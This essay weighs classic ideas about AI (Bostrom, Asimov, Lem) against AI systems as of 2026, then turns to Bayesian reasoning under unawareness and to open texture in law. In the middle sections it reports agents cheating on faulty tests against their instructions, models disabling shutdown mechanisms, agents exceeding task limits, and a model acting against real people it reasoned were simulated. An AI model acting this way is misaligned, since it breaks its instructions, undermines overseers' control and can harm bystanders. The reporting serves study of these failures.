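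Fanelli treats using a way of thinking about one problem to make progress on another as having a cost. An innovation is a revolution if it substantially changes these costs for a large share of the problems in a field, and the change lasts. The costs have no natural scale, so in practice the definition is closer to a checklist than a measurement. It is also too early to apply the definition to the Riemann proof, because nobody knows what mathematicians will do with the proof. For AI, Fanelli proposes a harder test than proving a famous conjecture. A system would have to recognise that the usual way of posing a group of problems was the obstacle, and replace it with one that reorganised several problems at once.

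Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, make a similar distinction and say when a new concept is worth having. Its definition and the solutions that use it should be shorter in total than the solutions without it. A 50-line definition that shortens each proof by 10 lines adds 40 lines overall if it is used in one proof, but saves 150 if it is used in twenty. The concept should also make it possible to solve some problems that were previously out of reach.

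They think current AI systems rarely invent such concepts on their own, and call this the vocabulary gap. They also describe a verifier gap, the difficulty of telling which new concepts to keep. Several checkers confirmed the Riemann proof within days, but no program could have determined whether its definitions were worth keeping, since that depends on mathematics nobody has done yet. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants his colleagues to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, which includes finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Digesting the Riemann proof would also show whether it contains a concept people can use elsewhere.

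Cao and Yang say that AI models inherit their concepts from their training data. This fits language models better than AlphaZero, which learned from games it played against itself and formed concepts that world champions didn't have. But AlphaZero worked with fixed rules and a clear standard of success. Schut and colleagues, not AlphaZero, chose which of its concepts were worth teaching, and they discarded more than 98% of the candidates. Cao and Yang mention one program, DreamCoder, that does some of this selection itself by collecting recurring pieces of its own code into a library for reuse, but only for a narrow range of programming tasks.

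## How older theories, thought experiments and fiction compare with the AI that came

Six well-known theories and stories about thinking machines date from before 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3: Nick Bostrom's four types of AI, the single scale of intelligence, the goal-maximising agent, instrumental goals, Isaac Asimov's robots and Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*. Several describe machines more capable than any company has released, so the absence of a predicted effect today doesn't refute them. But people also apply these ideas to present systems, about which there is now plenty of evidence.

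### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher, divided advanced AI into four types, or "castes", as *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains.

| Type | What it does | Closest example by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | ChatGPT as OpenAI first released it |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | A coding agent with a single task |
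| Sovereign | Acts on a broad, long-term mandate | No clear case |
| Tool | Does a job without pursuing goals | Software that predicts protein shapes |

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical essay from 2024, also counts ChatGPT as an oracle, and it counts OpenAI's Custom GPTs, which users can link to actions, as genies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Custom GPTs a year later, and didn't need to invent a different kind of machine to do so.

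Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, quotes Anthropic's description of an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. In Bostrom's terms, such an agent is an oracle (a system that answers questions) that a program repeatedly queries for the next action.

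Bostrom's types still describe what a system is doing, but they no longer sort machines into kinds, because the same model can be an oracle in one product and a genie in another. A law that allowed oracles and banned genies would have to regulate the software around the model. Bostrom partly anticipated this, since he thought that oracles, genies and sovereigns could ultimately do each other's work and differed mainly in how people would try to control them. *From Superinelligence*, a set of notes on his book, mentions genies that preview the expected outcome. Coding agents that ask for approval before making changes are similar.

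Some of the fit is due to vague definitions. Bostrom's definition of an oracle is broad enough to include a speaking clock as a simple case, and it gave no reason to expect that the first popular oracle would make up legal cases and quotations.

### A single scale of intelligence

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both pictured intelligence as a line running from a mouse, past a chimpanzee, to a village idiot and then Einstein, with the last two almost side by side and superintelligence far beyond them. The picture led people to expect that any machine able to do what only a few experts can do would already be able to do what most people can. It also suggested that machines would go from the village idiot to Einstein quickly, because the two were so close.

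AI did not master tasks in the order people had expected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that a model called GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored poorly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. People can solve all of these games, although players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and aim of each one.

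Scores then rose very fast:

| Date in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and invented a shorthand to keep track of each game's rules. Faisal (2026) stresses in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score in November required the adapted setup.

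These results fit the expectation about speed, but chess doesn't. Chess programs took about thirty years to get from the level of a weak club player to beating the world champion in 1997. The time machines take to cross the human range seems to depend on the task, which a single line can't represent.

The two columns of scores also make it hard to place a model on the scale. GPT-6 Astra could be placed at either 62.7% or 99.9%, although the model was the same. A person with only a notebook for a memory would play worse too, but nobody would conclude that the person had become less intelligent. This rarely matters when comparing people, because they bring their memories with them, but an engineer decides how much an AI system remembers. Its score therefore reflects both the model and its setup.

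The gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in puzzle games nearly closed within months. Even if AI keeps some strange weaknesses, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, people can't rely on any particular one lasting.

### The paperclip maximiser

In a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it turns the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, because it can always make more. Bostrom meant the story to show that a very intelligent machine could have a trivial goal, and that a harmless-sounding goal could be disastrous if the machine pursued it without limit.

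It also assumes a particular kind of agent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, defines a utility maximiser as a system that always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of value, given its beliefs. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the calculations are too hard. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser a pseudo-agent. A thermostat is near one end of the range, and a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is towards the other. A weak pseudo-agent might tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of if-then rules, without any tendency to look for strange new ways to keep it tidy.

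Some people expect pressure towards consistency to turn pseudo-agents into maximisers. Grace gives an example of how this could fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

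Three months before the release of ChatGPT, Grace described how the world might look if weak pseudo-agents were common, so the essay is unusually easy to check. In that world, AI systems would act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without trying to optimise the universe for Walmart, and it would be hard to say what any system's measure of value was. That describes most agents in 2026 well. Grace also suggested that most demand might be for systems that turn one thing into another, as a translator does, and that systems would rarely do anything shocking. But agents are now in wide use, and several were involved in serious security incidents in 2026.

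An experiment on cheating gives more direct evidence about whether agents have fixed goals. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the test anyway, which its instructions forbade. Some agents could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. These results for one model come from several of the 17 experiments:

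| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

A maximiser could react to some of this, since it can learn from a record of accepted work what will pass. The effect of a reminder is harder to explain as maximising. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84, though every agent already had the rule in its instructions. Cheating also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Claude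 Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The maximiser is therefore a misleading picture of how present agents behave. Older research on conformity in social psychology was a better guide. It found that people follow what they see others do, especially when the group approves, and Vaid used it to predict the effect of acceptance. None of the six ideas about AI would have led anyone to expect this effect, but the concept needed to predict it already existed. That favours the second camp, though conformity may be only part of the explanation. A teammate's cheat also gave agents a working method, which would explain why so many copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record.

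Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Cheating has also spread when no researcher planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and the platform automatically added those proofs to a library that other agents used. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another incident, in which agents would probably have found each other's messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that saw the messages may therefore have been the most likely to cheat anyway. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided what each agent saw.

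Sceptics' older ideas should face the same test. An article in Quillette argues that programmers have to put goals into software and that nothing in a program amounts to seeking. It cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" assumes what needs proving. McDermott's warning is still good advice, but the idea that software only does what a programmer put there also misleads people. Nobody programmed Vaid's agents to cheat, and they did so despite instructions not to.

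### Instrumental goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation, because these help with almost any aim. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence.

A modest version fits the evidence well. In security incidents in 2026, agents went beyond the limits of a task to get information or access that would help them with it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested models that had not been given the goal of staying on. Several sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

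The stronger version is that an agent will gather power in general because any goal gives it a reason to. Released systems provide little evidence for this. How often the models in the shutdown tests resisted depended on how the researchers phrased the instruction and where they put it, which suggests that their resistance was less steady than a drive would be.

"Instrumental goal" can also be vague enough to fit anything, because every task has intermediate steps. An agent that opens a file to read it has gained access to something as a means to an end. The idea deserves credit only where someone used it to name a particular means in advance, as Omohundro did with self-preservation.

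### Asimov's robots

Asimov's robots obey three laws, which he set out in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the other two. The laws are built into the robots' brains, so the plots are mostly about how a robot can follow them and still go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury runs in circles because its drive to obey a casually worded order exactly balances its drive to avoid danger.

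Readers could reasonably expect from this that a machine would reliably obey its deepest rules, and that trouble would come from conflicts between the rules or loopholes in them. Today's developers can't build in a rule like that. They train a model on examples and give it written instructions, but other things also influence what it does.

The best evidence comes from a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model had treated them as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

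Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, which suggested or stated that the person affected was real and unconnected with the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would cause harm and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16, it still continued in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

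Six of the seven models tested often took actions that they called harmful when asked. The size of this gap between what the models did and what they said depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Asimov foresaw one part of this. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective realises that a robot can harm someone if it doesn't know its action is harmful. In the novel a human has to deceive the robots, whereas Mythos 5 often came up with its own bad reasons for thinking that nobody real was involved. For example, it inferred that a project's owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated.

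There is a conceptual conflict over whether the model *knew* it was doing harm. People who know that an action is harmful usually say so when asked and usually take it into account when they act. Here those two signs of knowledge did not match, much as a ventilator separated the signs of death. This conflict is less new than the one over death, because people also deceive themselves, and Järviniemi and colleagues borrow the term "motivated reasoning" from psychology. A simpler explanation for some of the runs is that the model may not have considered the harm until the researchers asked about it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

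Asimov's robots mislead people about how firmly rules bind a machine, but fit better on how a machine can get round one.

### Golem XIV

Lem's *Golem XIV*, published in full in Polish in 1981, is about a computer that the American military builds to plan strategy. It loses interest in war, lectures to scientists on human limits, and finally falls silent. The book led readers to expect that a machine far more intelligent than humans would have little interest in human purposes.

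Golem closely resembles language models in that it has no fixed personality but can take on whichever one suits its audience. It does this to help people understand it. Lem wrote this when most fictional computers had either a flat mechanical voice or a single, humanlike character.

Other details fit badly. Golem refuses the work it was made for, whereas people use released models every day to write code and answer emails. Golem also tries hard to explain itself, while Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with very little explanation. Lem's main claim, about what a mind far beyond ours would care about, is still untested.

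Quoting only the passage about personality could make Lem look like a prophet. Selection can also affect which works people remember. If writers before 2020 had made 5,000 separate guesses about intelligent machines, each with a 1% chance of coming true, about 50 would have come true by luck, and people would remember those. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms and talk through screens, became a popular example of foresight after video calls became common. Few people now read the stories from that time whose predictions were wrong. The six ideas here are also famous, partly because readers keep finding them relevant, so their record is probably better than that of older ideas in general.

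### What an analogy can carry over

Thought experiments and analogies have helped scientists a great deal. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) describes how Einstein, at sixteen, wondered what he would see if he ran beside a beam of light, and how Newton asked whether the force that pulls an apple down also holds the moon. The essay concludes that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser reveals more about people's intuitions and fears than about AI. Einstein and Newton, though, could check what they imagined against equations and measurements. For example, a light wave that stood still beside a runner would have contradicted the known laws of electromagnetism. Bostrom had no such theory of superintelligence to check his story against.

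An analogy can make a possibility vivid, as the paperclip thought experiment does for the idea of harm without malice. It can also carry a structure, rightly or wrongly, from something familiar to something new. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they correctly described light bodies around a heavy centre, but they also wrongly assumed that electrons follow definite paths as planets do.

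Brock traces a version of the gorilla comparison to a 2015 interview in which Bostrom said that humans' greater intelligence gives them power over other animals, so machines more intelligent than humans could have power over humans. The fate of gorillas depends on what people do, and by analogy the fate of people would depend on what the machines do.

Brock objects that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which abilities would produce it. He thinks an argument for the conclusion has to say what the machine can do and how this becomes power over people who might resist. It is possible to check how far the two cases match:

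| Question | Humans and gorillas | AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| What is the source of power? | Language, tools and knowledge built up over generations | Much of the same knowledge, plus the access people grant |
| Did the weaker side make the stronger? | No | Yes, and it can test and retrain it |
| Can the two sides discuss terms? | No | Yes |
| Does the stronger side need the weaker? | No | So far, to run power stations and chip factories |
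| How fast can the stronger side multiply? | Over decades | As fast as it gets computers |

Humans dominate gorillas because millions of people cooperate and pass on what they learn. Even a very intelligent person is no match for a gorilla when alone and unarmed. The comparison with AI therefore leaves out several steps between greater intelligence and greater power. Most of the other differences between the two cases also favour people, but one doesn't, and the need for human workers could disappear as robots improve.

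The comparison still supports a narrower conclusion, that one group can decide another's future without hating it, simply by wanting land or food that the other depends on. This is a useful warning about machines that come to control what people need, but the comparison can't show that they will, or how likely this is. In Conitzer's story about ants, by contrast, the stronger side is trying to help.

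### How stories change expectations

Stories about AI also affect what people expect and fear. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope AI will free them from work but fear it will make them obsolete, and they hope it will give them power over others but fear it will rise against them.

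With Kate Coughlan, they then asked 1,078 people in Britain about these eight outcomes. Most caused more concern than excitement, and about a quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Fiction is a likely source of that mistake, since most films need a machine with a body, but the survey couldn't show where people had got the idea. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) came closer to showing that fiction affects opinion. In their survey of Americans, people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But this could partly be because people who already worry about such weapons choose to watch those films.

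Language models learn from the same stories. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested whether this affects the models' behaviour by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly chose bad behaviour more often, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut the rate from 45% to 9%.

Karl Marx's readers may have helped make his prediction fail by acting on it. Stories about AI could instead help bring about what they describe, which makes some of their successes hard to interpret. When a model resists shutdown in a test, Omohundro's argument may be right, or the model may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training one model with such stories and another without them, then giving both the same shutdown test.

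## How to reason when the list of possibilities is incomplete

The shutdown experiment would compare two explanations of why models resist shutdown: Omohundro's argument and the influence of stories. The real cause might be neither of these but something no one has thought of, which Stanford calls an unconceived alternative. Bayesian reasoning, the standard way to weigh explanations against evidence, has trouble when the real explanation isn't among those being considered.

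### The problem with "something else"

A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called its prior. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. After seeing the evidence, the Bayesian calculates:

new probability of H = (prior of H × likelihood on H) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood for every hypothesis)

If the list leaves out a hypothesis, the sum in the denominator of Bayes' theorem is too small, and the listed hypotheses look more probable than they should. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. The likelihood of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful (0.01⁵) and one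 in 3,125 if it is careless (0.2⁵). If her priors were equal, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

Then she realises that her test strips might be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. Even if she thinks contamination started out a thousand times less likely than a careless kitchen, it is now about three times as likely (3,125 ÷ 1,000).

She could have prepared for this by adding a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the listed possibilities is true. The statistician L. J. Savage recommended this in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Savage thought that the catch-all would be workable as long as its probability was small. George Barnard replied by asking how likely a penny is to land heads given "something else". Nobody can say, and the inspector would have the same problem. Suppose she gives the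 catch-all a prior of only 1% and divides the rest equally:

| Likelihood of five positives given "something else" | New probability that the kitchen is careless |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.99% |
| One in 100 | 61% |
| Certain | 1.6% |

A small prior is therefore not enough to let us safely ignore the catch-all hypothesis. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) calls the hypothesis's likelihood "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting the future of science.

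Another participant, Dennis Lindley, saw no difficulty, because all probabilities depend on assumptions and people can add a new hypothesis when they think of it. Barnard objected that probabilities based on different lists of hypotheses aren't comparable. For example, two forecasters might both give a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, one after considering three outcomes and the other after considering twelve. Egon Pearson remarked that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional but forget this by the time they reach the answer.

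Savage also gave an example of a question that leaves out possibilities. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, assumes that it has one, but it might instead turn straight into a gas or soften gradually as glass does. Someone who lists what a superintelligence might want likewise assumes that it wants something.

Salmon's solution is to compare only two theories at a time. The sum at the bottom of the formula is the same for both, so it cancels out:

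new ratio = ratio of priors × ratio of likelihoods

The inspector can say that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times more likely than a careful one without considering any other hypothesis. But the ratio doesn't show whether either hypothesis is any good. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon describes how nineteenth-century physicists compared the theory that light is a wave with the theory that it is a stream of particles. Neither could explain why a gas absorbs light of one precise wavelength and lets through light of almost the same wavelength. Salmon says that, with hindsight, the catch-all hypothesis that neither theory was right was looking very strong.

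Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but treat its prior and likelihood as unknown. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, they take it out of the catch-all and work out how well it fits the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the results are conditional on the truth being on the current list. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their method loses the standard guarantee that a Bayesian with enough evidence will settle on the true hypothesis. It offers a version of the method that keeps a form of this guarantee.

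Reasoners can get some warning that their list is incomplete when the listed hypotheses made some other result much more likely than the one that occurred. Five positives were very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so there was reason to look for another explanation. Low likelihood alone isn't enough, because any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million.

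### Adding a new possibility

Philosophers and economists call it awareness growth when someone starts to consider a possibility they hadn't thought of before. Ordinary Bayesian learning only rules possibilities out or changes their probabilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding new possibilities that keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones the same.

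Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to A, that the first superintelligence will be a single system, and 0.4 to B, that it will be several separate systems. The forecaster then thinks of C, copies that merge and split so often that nobody can count them, and gives it 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for the other two:

A = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

B = 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

A is still one and a half times as likely as B. If the forecaster later ruled C out, ordinary Bayesian updating would return A and B to 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule is Bayesian updating in reverse. The rule doesn't determine the 0.25 assigned to C. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note that it leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and add an assumption to narrow them down.

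The rule works badly if C bears on one old possibility more than the other. Perhaps the forecaster had always counted merging copies as several systems, without noticing that they might be a separate case. C should then take its probability from B alone:

| Possibility | Before | Ratios kept | C taken from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one system | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B: several systems | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
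| C: copies that merge and split | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A ÷ B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives a simpler example. You are about to see someone toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give Stonehenge 0.1. Keeping the old ratio of heads to lion would put each at 0.45, so tails would have a probability of 0.55. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and the lion should fall to 0.4.

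Mahtani compares this with a case that has the same structure but the opposite answer. You hear singing in the shower of a flat where, as far as you know, only Bob and his landlord live, and you think either is equally likely to be the singer. If you then realise there may be another tenant, it is reasonable to lower both probabilities equally. Mahtani concludes that your starting probabilities alone can't determine what to do, because they were the same in both cases. The answer also depends on your existing attitudes towards the possibility you hadn't consciously considered.

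In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a person who suspects their partner and best friend of having an affair. The partner had said they would be at work, but the person saw them enter the friend's house. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities the person had already considered changes. Someone who thinks new awareness should leave this ratio unchanged could say that the person first becomes aware of the party, keeping the ratio, and then learns something from it that changes the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps to justify the second change.

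Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by dividing the task differently. People should first work out how the new possibility changes the way they understand the old ones, and only then assign probabilities. This would help the forecaster, who would have to decide whether C had been part of B before calculating anything. Much of the answer would then come from judgement about how the concepts are related, which the ratio rule can't supply.

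People seem to use something like the rule when a surprise is limited. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker et al., 2025) reports an experiment that found no systematic departure from the rule when the new world contained elements of the old one. But when a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually replaced their whole model. Schipper (2025) suggests that this can be reasonable, because someone who isn't fully confident in their old probabilities may have grounds to drop them after becoming aware of something new. For example, a chemist who had been comparing two versions of the phlogiston theory in 1775 had little use for the ratio of their probabilities once the oxygen theory was established.

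### Estimating the chance of something new

People can sometimes estimate how likely they are to meet something new by counting past surprises. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple method in 1953, crediting the main idea to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases seen

Suppose a company has recorded 50 incidents with an AI model and sorted them into 12 kinds. Seven kinds account for 45 of the incidents, and the other five have happened once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%.

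We can see why this works by removing one incident from the record and checking whether its kind appears among the other 49. Five of the 50 incidents are the only ones of their kind, so each of them would have looked new to someone who knew only about the others.

The estimate gives the catch-all a probability without anyone having to describe what it contains. It doesn't measure how serious a new kind of incident would be. It also depends on how the company sorts its incidents. If the company used finer categories and 20 kinds had happened only once, the estimate would be 40%. An engineer who forces a strange incident into a familiar category lowers the estimate, so the method can miss gaps in people's concepts that they would want it to reveal.

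Good's method also assumes that past and future cases come from the same source, with each kind keeping the same chance of turning up. That is plausible for a naturalist who catches butterflies in one forest all summer. It is less plausible for AI, for several reasons:

- The next model may be able to do things that the recorded model couldn't.
- Engineers fix the failures they know about, so a larger share of later failures will be of kinds they haven't seen.
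- Incidents may not be independent. After one of Vaid's agents saw an accepted cheat, it usually cheated too, so 50 recorded cheats could all have started with one.
- A system that recognises what people are checking for might fail only in other ways, as Volkswagen's cars did.

The company can therefore put some trust in the 10% figure for the next incident with the same model doing the same work, but it would be unwise to treat it as an upper limit for a much more capable model.

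### Making decisions anyway

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson consider a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on a large scale. The policy-maker may refuse because of outcomes they can't describe, even if they think it would be better than doing nothing in every outcome they can.

This needn't be irrational. Suppose using the particles is 10 points better in the listed outcomes, and the catch-all has a probability of 0.1. The plan is worth trying only if it would be, on average, less than 90 points worse in the unlisted outcomes (0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90). The policy-maker can't calculate that average, but may have some idea whether it is likely to be that bad.

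Imagining that a plan's unlisted outcomes are terrible is not enough reason to reject it, because someone could reject any plan that way. Doing nothing also has unlisted outcomes, and some surprises are good. Steele and Stefánsson suggest expecting to have missed something when, for example, the action has no precedent or the situation is at least as complex as earlier ones in which people missed things. Building a superintelligence would meet both conditions.

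If people expect to learn about new possibilities later, they have a reason to keep their options open. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. It worked, but some other animals brought to Australia to control pests did a lot of harm. People can't take back a moth once they release it, but if they keep digging up cactus for now, they can still release the moth next year. Similarly, a company that delays publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are out. Waiting can also close off options, though. The cactus spreads, and a rival company may go ahead. In Conitzer's story, the ants kept dying of a fungus while humans stuck to actions that ants could recognise.

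Planners can also choose a plan that does tolerably well on many different models of the future, even if it isn't the best on any of them. Here are two plans for the forecaster's three possibilities, with invented values:

| Plan | A: one system | B: several systems | C: copies that merge and split | Average with A and B only | Average after adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch one system very closely | 100 | 10 | 0 | 64 | 48 |
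| Limit the supply of chips | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 55 |

Close watching looks slightly better than limiting chips until the forecaster thinks of C, after which limiting chips looks better. Someone who suspected the list was incomplete could have chosen to limit chips from the start, giving up only four points.

But a plan that does well on every listed possibility may still fail on an unlisted one, so it matters why the plan works. Limiting chips helps in both A and B because any AI system needs hardware, and that would probably be true even of a system nobody had imagined. This reasoning makes good use of the very general concepts the second camp relies on. A plan that did equally well in A and B for two unrelated reasons would deserve less trust.

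### Whether very large aims are still possible

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that none of this is enough for impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, however far away or far in the future. DiGiovanni says they can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so they can't simply calculate an action's expected value, and they can't trust their intuition to allow for the missing futures accurately enough. DiGiovanni therefore proposes an expected value that explicitly includes unawareness, but concludes that it doesn't let them rank one strategy above another.

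For example, suppose funding some safety research does 10 points of good in ways its funder can foresee, and its other effects could be worth anything from −100 to +100. The total could then be anything from −90 to +110. To assume that the unknown effects cancel out, the funder would need a reason to think they average close to zero.

Overlooked effects have made seemingly helpful actions harmful. Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from patients. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors did not know that mosquitoes carried the disease, so they could not have foreseen the harm by calculating from their list of possibilities.

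DiGiovanni's later summary, *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises so that critics can say which one they reject. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, one of several replies from a competition for critiques, objects that nobody can say when someone's understanding of a decision becomes too coarse for them to trust their best guess. DiGiovanni accepts a version of this, but holds that people's understanding is already too coarse when the goal is to promote the impartial good. There can be clear cases even without a sharp cutoff. People probably understand too little to trust a guess about how a law will affect the next million years, though it's harder to say whether that's true of the next ten.

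*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that people's lists of possibilities are incomplete, but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions. For instance, if a model deceived its testers, that is a reason not to release it, and we can see this without estimating the total value of the future. DiGiovanni could answer that an impartial altruist still needs to know whether acting on such reasons makes the world better overall. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, another entry, likewise says that impartial altruists have to account for every morally relevant consequence.

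Most institutions have narrower aims. A regulator whose job is to stop AI systems from causing deaths in the next few years can compare two rules by that standard, using incident records and tests, even though both will have later effects that nobody can trace. DiGiovanni's argument still counts against anyone who defends one of those rules by saying it will improve the whole future of humanity.

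## What happens to goals and laws when their concepts fail

A regulator whose job is to stop AI systems from causing deaths has to know what counts as an AI system, as causing a death, and as a death. Even the definition of death became unclear once ventilators could keep patients breathing after their brains had stopped working. If a term in an instruction stops fitting the world, people who want to obey may not know how, and others can use the ambiguity as an excuse not to.

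### Open texture

In his 1945 paper *Verifiability*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that better definitions cannot prevent this. He asked what people would say about an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Their present concept of a cat doesn't settle whether to call the animal a cat or a new species. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture.

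Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already disagree about some shades, and a paint company can fix that with a colour chart. A word has open texture if it could become unclear in a case nobody has thought of, even if everyone applies it confidently today. "Death" had open texture in 1940, though doctors rarely had trouble using it. Someone could add a clause about giant cats to the definition of "cat", but the definition would always fail to cover other possibilities.

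H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, they haven't fully decided what they want. Until a child turns up with the toy, they haven't weighed quiet in the park against the child's enjoyment, so a judge can't settle the case by reading the rule more carefully.

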